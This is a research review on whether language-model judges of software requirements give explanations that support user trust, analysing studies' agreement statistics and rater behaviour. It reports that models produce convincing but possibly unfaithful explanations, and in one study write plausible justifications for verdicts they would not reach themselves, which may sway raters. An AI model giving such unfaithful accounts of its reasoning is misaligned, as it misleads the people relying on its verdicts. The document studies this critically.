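# Whether language models can explain their quality judgements of technical specifications in ways that support user trust

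## Requirements, quality criteria and language models as judges

Engineers have begun asking large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether the requirements in their draft specifications are well written. The model returns a verdict, for instance that a sentence is ambiguous, with an explanation in ordinary prose. A fluent explanation makes the verdict easier to accept, but whether it gives the user a good reason to accept it depends on what engineers mean by a good requirement and on how the model arrives at its verdict.

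### Requirements and specifications

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or be. The international standard for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines it as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. Most requirements are "shall" sentences, such as "The app shall display the elapsed time." A specification is the structured collection of requirements that describes a system before a team builds it. Designers work from it, testers derive their tests from it, and a customer and a supplier may base a contract on it.

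A flaw in one sentence can therefore affect later work. If "fast" means one second to the customer and ten to the supplier, the supplier builds the wrong thing in good faith, and somebody has to redo the design, the code and the tests. IREB, which certifies requirements engineers, says in its textbook, the *Foundation Level Handbook*, that fixing a missed or wrong requirement during implementation or operation can easily cost ten to a hundred times as much as specifying it properly at the start. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but few engineers would dispute that late fixes cost more. Catching flaws early takes careful reading by people who have other work to do, and *DeepQuali* (Trendowicz, Seifert and colleagues, 2026) describes this checking as the least automated stage of requirements work.

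### Nine characteristics of a good requirement

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 lists nine quality characteristics that a single requirement should have. The definitions below are condensed from *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024) and *Stakeholder Requirements Definition* (Faisandier, Roedler and colleagues), an article in an online guide to systems engineering. The examples of failing requirements are invented, all for a stopwatch app on a phone.

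| Characteristic | Meaning | A requirement that fails | What a reviewer needs besides the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | The amount of detail suits the level of the system, without needless design decisions | "The app shall keep lap times in an SQLite database." | The level that the specification addresses |
| Complete | The sentence contains everything a reader needs to understand it | "The app shall sound an alarm." (When?) | Nothing, for gaps in the wording; the underlying need, for gaps in the substance |
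| Conforming | The wording follows an approved template | "It would be nice if laps had names." | The template |
| Correct | The sentence represents the need accurately | "The app shall store 5 laps", where the client wanted 50 | The client's need |
| Feasible | The team can build it within its constraints at acceptable risk | "The app shall run for a year on one battery charge." | Budget, schedule, technology, law |
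| Necessary | Without it the system would lack something that no other requirement supplies | "The app shall show the phase of the moon." | The client's need and the other requirements |
| Singular | It covers one capability, characteristic, constraint or quality factor | "The app shall record laps and send them by email." | Nothing |
| Unambiguous | It allows only one interpretation | "The app shall show lap times over the total time." (Above it, or covering it?) | At most a glossary |
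| Verifiable | Someone can prove, ideally by measuring, that the finished system meets it | "The app shall be pleasant to use." | Usually nothing |

"Appropriate" is probably the least obvious of these. It means, as in NASA's checklist for requirements, that engineers should state what they need and not how to provide it. For the stopwatch, they should state that users need their laps saved and leave the choice of database to the developers.

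The last column matters for an automated judge. A careful reader can find most problems with singularity, ambiguity and verifiability, and some with completeness, in the sentence itself. But the sentence alone doesn't show whether the client wanted 5 laps or 50. The standard similarly distinguishes requirements verification, which confirms that requirements are well formed, from requirements validation, which confirms that they define the system the stakeholders intended. The *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), warns that a requirement can follow every writing rule and still be neither correct nor feasible. INCOSE added at the time that no AI tool could validate requirements and that the project team had to do it by hand. Judges now return verdicts on all nine characteristics, but their verdicts on those that depend on the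 project can only be as good as the project information in their input.

INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements*, which covers engineered systems of every kind, uses the same nine characteristics and adds concrete writing rules. The summary sheet for version 4 (2023) lists 42 rules, such as avoiding "and" between clauses, and has a matrix that links each rule to the characteristics it supports. Teams that work in short development cycles often write user stories instead of "shall" sentences ("As a runner, I want to record laps so that I can compare them") and check them against INVEST: a story should be independent of other stories, negotiable, valuable to the user, estimable in effort, small and testable. The two lists can conflict, because the details of a story should stay open to discussion under INVEST, whereas INCOSE treats a requirement as an obligation that the parties have agreed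 to. A reader therefore learns little from a verdict of "good" without knowing which list the judge applied.

### A requirement that fails

Lubos and colleagues used a small stopwatch app with ten requirements in their study of a language model as a judge. One of the requirements looks harmless but has several flaws. The app "shall be optimized for performance, ensuring that it operates efficiently", and it must run "without significant lag or errors". A language model generated this requirement, and the researchers deliberately left its flaws in place.

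The requirement is ambiguous. "Significant" and "efficient" are both on INCOSE's list of vague adjectives to avoid, and their meaning here depends on the user. Half a second of lag would not matter to a cook timing eggs but would make the stopwatch useless to a sprint coach. The vague wording also makes the requirement hard to verify. A tester who measures a lag of 200 milliseconds cannot say whether the app has passed, because there is no figure to compare with. The requirement is incomplete, since INCOSE expects a performance requirement to state how well the system must perform and under what conditions, and this one states neither. It is also not singular, because it covers two different qualities, lag and errors. A version of the app that responds instantly and then crashes would meet half of the requirement, so nobody could record a clear pass or fail.

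Two further failures are more debatable. The sentence uses the usual "shall", but its "ensuring that" clause resembles the statements of purpose that INCOSE wants kept out of requirements, so it arguably does not conform to a good template. It may also fail on "appropriate", because it is as general as a customer's wish and gives a developer little guidance on what to build.

The software engineers in the study failed the sentence, by majority, on four characteristics: complete, conforming, singular and unambiguous. The model failed it on those four and also on appropriate and verifiable. Both accepted it as correct, feasible and necessary. The model's answer on "verifiable" seems better supported, because INCOSE holds that an ambiguous requirement is neither verifiable nor correct. By that reasoning, the engineers were inconsistent in accepting an ambiguous sentence as verifiable and correct,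 and the model was inconsistent only in accepting it as correct. This is probably because people take "correct" to mean that the client wants the requirement, and the project description did name an efficient and reliable tool as the goal.

A repaired version might read, "With 100 laps in memory, the app shall show the stopwatch running within 100 milliseconds of a tap on 'Start'." A tester could now check whether the app meets this requirement, though the figures are made up and errors would need a separate requirement.

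### How a language model judge works

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, give a general definition of a language model judge as a function:

$$E(\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{R}) \rightarrow (\mathcal{Y}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F})$$

The inputs are the type of evaluation $\mathcal{T}$ (judging one text, comparing two, or ranking several), the criteria $\mathcal{C}$, the text $\mathcal{X}$ and, if there is one, a reference answer $\mathcal{R}$. The outputs are the verdict $\mathcal{Y}$ and, optionally, an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ and feedback $\mathcal{F}$ on how to improve the text. The definition does not require $\mathcal{E}$ to describe how the function produced $\mathcal{Y}$.

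The model's input is a prompt about a page long. Lubos and colleagues wrote a template with slots for the name of one characteristic, its definition, a description of the project and the requirement. The rest of the template is fixed instructions to answer yes or no, explain the decision and suggest a better version. To judge the stopwatch sentence on all nine characteristics, the researchers fill in the template nine times. The verdict on ambiguity therefore can't affect the verdict on verifiability, even though the two properties depend on each other. The prompt also doesn't include a template for wording requirements, so when the model rejects the sentence as non-conforming, it has no approved wording to compare it with.

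Trendowicz and colleagues had GPT-4o score user stories from 1 to 4 on each INVEST criterion, with an explanation. It also had to list specific problems, giving the severity of each and suggested solutions. Their prompt named INVEST but didn't define its criteria, so the model had to fill in the definitions from its training.

The model produces its answer in the same way whatever the prompt. It computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) given all the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. It generates both the "no" and the explanation this way, in an order that depends on the prompt. No separate component inspects the calculation behind the "no" and reports on it.

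An older kind of checker searches requirements for words on a list such as INCOSE's. When it flags the stopwatch sentence and prints "contains the vague term 'significant'", that reason is the cause of the flag, because the program flags a sentence only when it finds a listed word. A language model can print the same reason, which may be just as true of the sentence, but its design does not guarantee that the term caused the flag.

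Few studies of language models as judges in software engineering deal with requirements or specifications. A review by He and colleagues found 42 studies up to August 2025, of which 27 dealt with generated code and only four with requirements, user stories or system specifications. Much of what researchers know about judges' explanations therefore comes from other kinds of text.

### Measuring whether the verdicts are right

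Researchers usually compare a judge's verdicts with those of people, using three measures. Take "flawed" as the finding of interest. A true positive (TP) is a flaw that both the judge and the people report, a false positive (FP) is one that only the judge reports, and a false negative (FN) is one that only the people report. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

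Precision is the share of the judge's reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the judge reports, if the people are right about what is real. The third measure, Cohen's kappa, treats both sides as fallible and corrects their agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of cases on which the two sides agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label "flawed". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

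The stopwatch app supplies a worked example. Ten requirements and nine characteristics make 90 verdicts. The model reported 50 flaws and the engineers 28, with 25 in common, so there were 25 false positives, 3 false negatives and 37 cases in which both sides found nothing wrong. Precision is 25/50 = 0.50 and recall is 25/28 = 0.89. The two sides agreed in 62 of 90 cases, or 69%, which sounds respectable. But chance alone would give

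$$p_e = \frac{50}{90}\cdot\frac{28}{90} + \frac{40}{90}\cdot\frac{62}{90} \approx 0.48$$

and kappa comes to about 0.40. High recall on its own is cheap: a judge that called everything flawed would reach a recall of 1, with a precision of 0.31 and a kappa of exactly 0.

Errors in the human judgements carry over into these figures. For example, the model judged the stopwatch sentence not verifiable, and this counts as one of the 25 false positives even though INCOSE's rules support it. All three measures would also be the same if the model gave absurd explanations or none at all.

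### Four questions about an explanation

Explanations need to be tested separately from the verdicts they explain. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, correct if what it states about the text is true, and faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the verdict. It is useful for trust if it helps a user accept the right verdicts and reject the wrong ones.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a judge finds that the stopwatch requirement is not singular and explains, "The sentence combines speed and freedom from errors, which need separate tests." This explanation is convincing and true of the sentence. But if the judge would have answered "not singular" for any sentence, the two qualities had no effect on the verdict, and the explanation is unfaithful. This is plausible, because the model that Lubos and colleagues tested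 found all ten stopwatch requirements not singular, including one that only has the app display the total time since the last reset. The engineers judged seven of the ten singular. If a user read equally convincing reasons for all ten verdicts, those reasons would not help the user identify the seven doubtful ones.

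## Plausibility: what software engineers made of the explanations

The software engineers who assessed the stopwatch app found the model's reasons convincing. Lubos and colleagues showed them the model's ten explanations of why no requirement was singular, and the engineers rated all ten plausible, even though they had earlier judged seven of the requirements singular. These results can both hold because a plausibility rating doesn't measure whether the verdict is right.

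### What a plausibility rating measures

Plausibility is how convincing a reader finds an explanation. This definition comes from research on language-processing systems in general, where *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts plausibility with faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model's verdict is wrong. Plausibility also depends on the reader, so an explanation that convinces a student may not convince someone who has written specifications for twenty years.

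Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words people highlighted, or by asking people what they think of the explanation. Studies of requirements have mostly asked people. Doing so requires few resources and no access to the inside of the model, which probably partly explains why most evaluations of language models' explanations of their own answers concentrate on plausibility, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) observes.

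A user of a judge mostly wants to know whether to accept the verdict. Plausibility helps with that only if explanations of right verdicts convince readers more often than explanations of wrong ones. Write $R$ for a right verdict, $W$ for a wrong one and $C$ for an explanation that the reader finds convincing. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(W \mid C)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)} \cdot \frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(C \mid W)}$$

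The last fraction is how many times more often right verdicts come with convincing explanations than wrong verdicts do. If it equals 1, a convincing explanation doesn't change the odds that the verdict is right. Lubos and colleagues published figures detailed enough to estimate it roughly.

### Convincing reasons for disputed verdicts

Their study used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an openly available model, as the judge. The researchers set its temperature to 0.01, which makes a model pick the most probable next word almost every time. Besides the ten stopwatch requirements, the model judged 63 requirements for DigitalHome, a smart-home prototype, taken from a collection of public projects' requirements documents. It gave 90 verdicts for the stopwatch and 567 for DigitalHome, each with an explanation.

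At least four people with a software engineering background assessed each requirement. They needed practical experience of software projects, but not expertise in requirements. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025), which uses the study as an example, calls them "expert human judges", which overstates the expertise required. In the first phase, the "independent assessment", the raters had only the project description and the definitions of the characteristics. The majority decided. If there was no majority, as in a two-two split, or if most raters were unsure, the researchers counted the requirement as flawed. This rule favours a model that reports many flaws.

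In the second phase, the "bound assessment", the raters saw the model's verdict and explanation. They said whether they agreed with the verdict and rated the explanation as plausible, implausible or neutral. The table shows these ratings beside the number of requirements that the raters and the model had each accepted independently.

| Characteristic | Stopwatch: raters / model accepted (of 10) | Stopwatch: plausible explanations | Smart home: raters / model accepted (of 63) | Smart home: plausible explanations |
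|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 7 / 3 | 100% | 60 / 12 | 70% |
| Complete | 2 / 2 | 100% | 53 / 15 | 100% |
| Conforming | 6 / 5 | 100% | 61 / 42 | 100% |
| Correct | 9 / 6 | 80% | 63 / 27 | 100% |
| Feasible | 10 / 10 | 100% | 61 / 56 | 100% |
| Necessary | 10 / 10 | 100% | 59 / 48 | 100% |
| Singular | 7 / 0 | 100% | 57 / 5 | 80% |
| Unambiguous | 5 / 2 | 100% | 49 / 18 | 100% |
| Verifiable | 6 / 2 | 100% | 51 / 2 | 70% |

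The raters found the explanations plausible almost regardless of whether they agreed with the verdicts. The most extreme case was the "correct" criterion in the smart home specification. The raters had judged all 63 requirements correct and the model rejected 36 of them, yet the raters found all of its explanations plausible.

For the stopwatch, the percentages amount to 88 plausible explanations out of 90. The raters' independent judgements had contradicted the model's verdicts in 28 cases, so the raters found the explanation plausible in at least 26 of them. If both implausible explanations belonged to disputed verdicts, the last fraction in the formula would reach its maximum of 1.08, and a plausible explanation would raise the chance that a verdict matches the raters' own from 69% to 70%.

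The smart home needs one more step, because the two sides agreed so little there. The published precision and recall imply that the model reported 342 flaws and the raters 58, with 43 in common. (The raters' acceptances in the table leave only 53 flaws, a discrepancy that the paper does not explain.) The two sides therefore agreed on 253 of 567 verdicts, and

$$p_o = \frac{253}{567} \approx 0.446 \qquad p_e = \frac{342}{567}\cdot\frac{58}{567} + \frac{225}{567}\cdot\frac{509}{567} \approx 0.418$$

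which gives a kappa of 0.05, as published. This is barely better than chance. If all the unconvincing explanations belonged to disputed verdicts, a plausible explanation would raise the chance of agreement from 45% to about 49%. That figure is approximate, because the percentages seem to be rounded to tens: 50 explanations out of 63 would be 79% and 51 would be 81%, but the paper gives 80%.

The smart home results offer some evidence that the raters did not accept explanations indiscriminately. Plausibility fell below 100% on three characteristics, "appropriate", "singular" and "verifiable", which are also the three where the model's judgements differed most from the raters'. The model accepted only 2 of the 63 requirements as verifiable, while the raters accepted 51. Even on these three characteristics, though, the raters found 70% or 80% of the explanations plausible.

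Two stopwatch requirements were identical except that one lets users start the stopwatch by tapping a prominent "Start" button and the other lets them pause it by tapping a prominent "Pause" button. The model judged that the wording of the first conforms to an approved template and that the wording of the second does not. At least one of these verdicts must be wrong, since conformance depends only on the form of the sentence. The raters, who had made the same distinction themselves in the first phase, nevertheless rated both explanations plausible.

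A reader can find the reasons for a verdict convincing and still reject the verdict, probably because the reasons are often true even when they don't justify it. For example, a judge could object that the "Start" requirement doesn't say how prominent the button must be. That is true, and a reader may well agree. But whether it makes the requirement ambiguous depends on how much vagueness a team can tolerate, which can't be determined from the sentence itself. Almost any requirement could say more than it does, so a judge that looks for objections will usually find a true one.

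Lubos and colleagues read the same pattern more favourably. They observe that the raters found the explanations meaningful whether or not they agreed with the verdict, and take this as a sign that the model is transparent about its reasoning. But the raters had no evidence of how the model reached its verdicts beyond its own account. The ratings do show that a rather old model can write readable objections to requirements, and that these objections look reasonable to software engineers.

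### What changed when the raters saw the model's answer

Agreement rose sharply in the second phase.

| Measure | Stopwatch, independent | Stopwatch, bound | Smart home, independent | Smart home, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The model's verdicts were the same in both phases, but the raters' judgements changed, and the researchers scored the model against those judgements. The rise in precision from 0.50 to 0.88 therefore means that the raters accepted more of the model's verdicts, not that the verdicts were more accurate than they had seemed.

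Lubos and colleagues assume that the model's answers helped correct the raters' assessments by giving them a new perspective on the requirements. This may well have happened in some cases. The raters had originally judged that the sentence about running "without significant lag or errors" was verifiable, and the model was right to object under INCOSE's rules. They had also judged that a requirement was singular when it lets users enter a split time and has the app display it, which is arguably two things.

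Other changes are harder to describe as corrections. A recall of exactly 1.0 means that, by the raters' second judgement, the model had missed no flaws. In the first phase, however, they had found three flaws in the stopwatch requirements that the model had missed, all in one sentence: "The app shall display the total time elapsed since the last reset." The raters had judged this sentence incomplete and ambiguous, and said it did not conform to a template.

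The raters had a good case on ambiguity, at least. If a runner starts the stopwatch, pauses it for five minutes and then resumes, the "total time elapsed since the last reset" could include or exclude those five minutes, so two developers could build different stopwatches from that sentence. The paper doesn't record why the raters objected, so they may have had something else in mind. But after they saw the model's verdict and explanation, they no longer reported this flaw or the other two. If the explanations had only corrected mistakes, the raters would probably have kept at least some well-founded objections.

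According to the paper, the number of model-reported stopwatch flaws that the raters rejected also fell, from 25 to 5. Seven of the original 25 concerned singularity. Even if all five remaining rejections were among those seven, the raters had stopped rejecting at least two of the model's singularity verdicts, although the model had given the same singularity verdict for every requirement.

The published figures for the second phase do not quite add up. A precision of 0.8837 with five false alarms means 38 accepted flaws out of 43. But the model had reported 50 flaws, and the paper doesn't say what happened to the other seven. One possibility is that the raters couldn't decide on those seven and the researchers left them out of the precision. Suppose that the raters also agreed with all 40 of the model's passes. They would then have called 38 items flawed and 45 fine, with 7 undecided, so

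$$p_o = \frac{38 + 40}{90} \approx 0.867 \qquad p_e = \frac{50}{90}\cdot\frac{38}{90} + \frac{40}{90}\cdot\frac{45}{90} \approx 0.457$$

and kappa comes to 0.7545, which matches the published value to four decimals. This is a reconstruction, and it has two awkward consequences. Under the paper's own rule, undecided items count as flaws, which would have given a precision of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.89, so the researchers would have had to drop the rule in the second phase. And the same assumption does not work for the smart home, where it gives a kappa of 0.27 or 0.28 and the paper reports 0.22. The direction of the change is clear in both projects, but its exact size is less certain than four decimals suggest.

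The study's more serious weakness is its lack of a control group. Every rater in the second phase saw the verdict and the explanation together and judged the model's suggested rewrite in the same phase, so any of the three could have influenced their answers. Some raters may have deferred to the verdict without giving much weight to the reasons. The rewrites may also have had an effect, since raters considered between 90% and 100% of the stopwatch rewrites an improvement, depending on the characteristic, and a sentence can look flawed next to a better version even if it was good enough before. The question had also changed from "is this requirement singular?" to "do you agree that it isn't?", and people may find it easier to agree than to object. Finally, the raters were looking at the requirements for a second time.

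To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have needed at least one group that saw only the verdict and another that reassessed the requirements without a verdict or explanation. Showing some raters an explanation for the opposite verdict would also have been useful. If those raters had moved just as far in the other direction, the explanations would have been persuading raters rather than correcting their judgements.

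A more recent study, *LLM-Assisted INVEST Evaluation and Improvement of User Stories* by Hernández-Agüero, Quesada-López and Chaves-Sánchez, avoided measuring agreement in this way. GPT-5.1 and three experienced requirements engineers independently scored 49 user stories from a scholarship management system, then scored them again after the model had helped to rewrite them. The researchers calculated agreement only from the first scores because they thought the later ones risked circularity and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to a figure or answer one has already seen). By that standard, the figures to cite from Lubos and colleagues are 0.40 and 0.05. Baltes and colleagues seem to have taken the same view, since they summarise the agreement as moderate for simple requirements and poor for more complex ones.

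*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find flaws better with a model's help. Its 34 participants, all computer engineering students, looked for flaws in two video game specifications, one with ChatGPT and one without. The researchers had fixed the right answers beforehand, so students gained nothing by agreeing with the model when it was wrong. Their scores for detecting flaws, which combine precision and recall, were about 8% lower with ChatGPT, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. The students chose what to ask, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explanations either. Still, if a model's comments reliably corrected inexperienced reviewers, the scores would probably have been higher with ChatGPT.

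### Eight questions for four experts

Trendowicz and colleagues put more detailed questions to far fewer people. They tested their tool, DeepQuali, at two small German software companies, one building a portal for online health courses and the other a system for managing vehicle data. Two experts from each company first scored five of their own company's user stories on the INVEST criteria and on readiness for implementation, and GPT-4o scored the same stories. The experts then went through the model's output with a researcher in a workshop, discussed it as a group and afterwards answered a survey individually. The first company had time for only three of its five stories.

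In the survey, the experts rated the output on eight criteria: whether it was accurate, complete, relevant, explainable and clear, actionable, consistent, aware of the project's context, and in line with established quality criteria. "Explainable and clear" meant that the tool explained clearly, concisely and specifically why it had flagged part of a story. This is close to plausibility, though an explanation can be clear without being convincing. The table gives each expert's median rating for this criterion and for accuracy, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

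| Output that the experts rated | Company 1: explainable and clear (Expert 1 / Expert 2) | Company 1: accurate | Company 2: explainable and clear (Expert 1 / Expert 2) | Company 2: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVEST scores | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Readiness for implementation | 3 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| List of problems | 4 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Company's own criteria | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | – | – |

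Twelve of the fourteen medians for "explainable and clear" are 3 or 4, so the experts mostly agreed that the explanations were clear. With four experts and at most five stories each, the differences between the cells mean little. The person who built the tool also designed and ran the study. The experts discussed the output together before rating it, so their opinions are not independent.

The experts scored the stories before they saw the model's answers, so their accuracy ratings can be compared with their own earlier scores. At the first company, Expert 1's INVEST scores matched the model's exactly in only 7 of 30 cases, and never on "negotiable", "valuable" or "testable". Yet this expert gave the model's INVEST assessments a median of 3 for accuracy. Expert 2 matched the model in 14 of 30 cases and gave a median of 2. An exact match is a strict test on a four-point scale, and the accuracy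 ratings cover only three of the five stories. Still, Expert 1, like the stopwatch raters, seems to have been more willing to accept the model's assessments after seeing them than the earlier scores would suggest.

The experts at both companies liked having explanations with the scores. Those at the first company found the explanations very helpful for understanding the assessments, and those at the second said the explanations improved their understanding of the tool's "reasoning". The second comment shows how easily a reader can mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one, because the experts had no way to check whether the model had arrived at its scores in the way it described.

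The experts' main criticism was that the tool was not integrated into their daily work, but they also found fault with the assessments. Those at the second company had the impression that the tool searched for problems even when there were none. DeepQuali's prompt may have encouraged this, because it required the model to list specific problems. The prompt that Lubos and colleagues used could have a similar effect, because it asked for an improved version of every requirement, whatever the verdict. Neither study compared its prompt with one that left out the request, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

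The experts at the second company were also confused when the model listed no problems with a story under any INVEST criterion but still gave it less than the top score for readiness. A rater who considers one explanation at a time, without comparing the list of problems with the score, would probably miss this inconsistency because each explanation can make sense on its own.

The experts also complained about phrases such as "it may" and "it could", and wanted more definite assessments. This is understandable, since a developer has to decide whether to change the story or leave it alone. But telling the model to write "is" instead of "may be" would make the explanations sound more convincing without making the verdicts more reliable. In some cases the hedge was probably warranted. DeepQuali assessed the stories one at a time, and the same experts pointed out that nobody can properly judge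 whether a story is independent without seeing the others.

### Other ways of rating explanations

In a study by Bashir and colleagues (2025), which Broccia and colleagues summarise, industry experts rated explanations of ambiguous requirements on naturalness, adequacy, usefulness and relevance. The average was 3.84 out of 5. That is a good score but well below the 100% in most of the plausibility table, perhaps because a five-point scale lets raters express mild reservations that they cannot record when choosing mainly between plausible and implausible. The average is hard to interpret, though, because it combines four very different qualities, and an explanation could score well on naturalness alone by being well written.

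Andersson and Wang (2026), in *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, studied explanations for a related task, classifying requirements. They gave three models requirements labelled "functional" or "non-functional" and asked them to explain why each label was appropriate. Ten raters, seven students and three professionals, then compared six pairs of explanations for clarity, correctness, completeness, logical flow, conciseness and faithfulness to the input (whether the explanation stuck to the requirement and made no unsupported claims). They also rated how helpful the explanations were, and the ratings averaged 3.77 and 3.80 out of 5 for the two kinds of prompt.

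When asked about correctness, raters most often answered that the two explanations were about the same. Their preferences depended mostly on presentation. One rater, who found many of the explanations very similar, wrote, "I usually leaned toward the one that was a bit clearer". Raters in many plausibility studies probably also judge the writing when they can't see a factual difference or lack the expertise to see one. Eight of the ten raters here described themselves as beginners in requirements engineering.

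Andersson and Wang also gave the same pairs to another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which would be a cheap replacement for human raters. Its answers matched the majority of the human raters in 28 of 36 comparisons, but in many of those matches neither the model nor the majority reported a difference. The model also gave every pair the same helpfulness score, 4 out of 5, so its scores could not help anyone tell a good explanation from a bad one.

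In that study the models had to defend a label that somebody else had chosen. Unterbusch and Vogelsang (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration*, did the same with verdicts on quality, and their results show that a plausible explanation may have little to do with a model's own judgement. They used Mercedes-Benz requirements containing vague words such as "certain" or "appropriate". The company's test engineers had already decided whether the vague word in each one was a defect or harmless. For 240 of these requirements, the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini the engineers' decision and had it write a reason to match. They then checked the reasons themselves, made small edits where necessary, and ended up with plausible reasoning for all 240.

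One requirement, for instance, has the system send an alarm to the "appropriate" audio output of the selected occupants. The engineers considered the word harmless, so the model's explanation was that the context makes it clear which output is meant. When the same model classified the requirements itself, without examples, it labelled almost everything a defect. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about three quarters of the harmless requirements. Half of the 240 were harmless, so for most of those 120 it had presumably written a plausible case against the verdict it would have reached unaided. The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers edited the explanations and were the only people to judge them, but the model could evidently argue plausibly for verdicts it would not have reached itself.

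In the tool that Unterbusch and Vogelsang propose, users accept or correct each explanation rather than simply rating it, and the model receives the approved explanations as examples for later requirements. A correction is more informative than a rating of "implausible" because it records what was wrong. It also takes more effort, and a user in a hurry can still approve whatever sounds reasonable.

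Another approach is to make raters check the evidence. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) does this with explanations by GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 of why a requirement is linked to another project document. Raters score each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and, separately, for how well it rests on evidence from the documents. They do not score how convincing it is. An explanation that contradicts the documents gets the lowest score for correctness, however well it reads, so raters have to open the documents to check for contradictions.

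## Correctness: whether the reported flaw is in the text

A convincing explanation can still say something false about the requirement. Summaries of the research sometimes confuse plausibility with correctness. He and colleagues, for example, write in their review that the model in the stopwatch study gave "reliable explanations", but the raters had judged only whether the explanations were plausible. Testing their reliability would have required checking each one against the requirement and the project description.

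### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

When a judge assesses a requirement, its explanation is correct, for the most part, if the requirement has the flaw the judge reports.

A judge can reach the correct verdict but explain it incorrectly. Suppose it rejects "The app shall sound an alarm" and explains that the sentence combines two functions. The sentence contains only one function, but the judge is right to reject it because it omits when the alarm should sound. A developer who believed the explanation would try to split the requirement and wouldn't add the missing condition.

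Researchers can check a judge at three levels of detail: whether it rejects flawed requirements, whether it names the right quality characteristic, and whether it points to the same defect in the wording that a competent reader would. Only the third check fully tests the explanation, and most of the evidence on requirements covers only the first two.

### Ten models and thirteen requirements

The largest test of this kind is a benchmark that systems engineering researchers published in September 2026. They tested ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on thirteen requirements from a crowdsourced competition to design a manipulator for NASA's Astrobee robot. Three evaluators, two with decades of experience, assessed every requirement independently and then settled their differences in discussion. They used seven of INCOSE's nine characteristics, leaving out "feasible" and "verifiable"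 because the project documents contained too little information about what the organisation could do.

Each model received all thirteen requirements in one prompt, with the definitions, a project description and an account of how people would use the system. The prompt told it to be critical and thorough, and to explain each flaw in a sentence or two. The researchers ran every model 100 times. The table gives the median share of the experts' flaws that each model found (its recall) and its median F1 score, a common way of combining precision and recall:

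$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Model | Released | Flaws found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 3% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13% | 0.18 |
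| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 10% | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 33% | 0.40 |

According to the abstract, the best Anthropic model found 47% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound items. In the detailed results, those figures come from two different models. Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound items, while GPT-5 found 47% and wrongly flagged 24%.

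Both companies have since released newer generations that supersede all ten models. These successors may not do better, since GPT-5 outperformed the three later OpenAI models among the ten. The same was true on a second set of requirements, where GPT-5 found 61% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 found 53%. The evidence against steady progress is weaker for Anthropic. On the NASA set, the share of flaws its models found rose from 3% to 33% in eight months, and the only drop, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, was a single flaw. But on the second set, Opus 4.7 found fewer flaws than Sonnet 4.6 (35% compared with 40%).

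The second set consisted of twenty requirements for a device that fetches books for wheelchair users. Engineering students with no previous education in systems engineering wrote them in twenty minutes, after a guest lecture on requirements. Precision was much higher here, at 0.97 for GPT-5 compared with 0.39 on the NASA set, partly because the students' requirements had so many flaws. GPT-5's figures imply that the experts marked nearly 60% of all items as flawed, so even random flags would often have been right.

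The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Its median recall stayed between 32% and 40%, with no trend. The runs differed greatly even at temperature 0, which is more worrying for a user. At that setting, the model found 20% of the flaws in its worst run and 50% in its best. An engineer who submits the same specification twice may therefore get two quite different lists of flaws, both with a neat explanation for every item.

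### Which flaws the models missed

Results for individual characteristics are available only for Claude Opus 4.7. Readers can work out how many flaws of each kind the experts had found, because the published rates for each characteristic are multiples of a fixed fraction (one ninth for "correct", for example).

| Characteristic | Flaws found by experts (of 13) | Opus 4.7: median share found | Opus 4.7: median share of sound requirements wrongly flagged |
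|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming | 10 | 50% | 67% |
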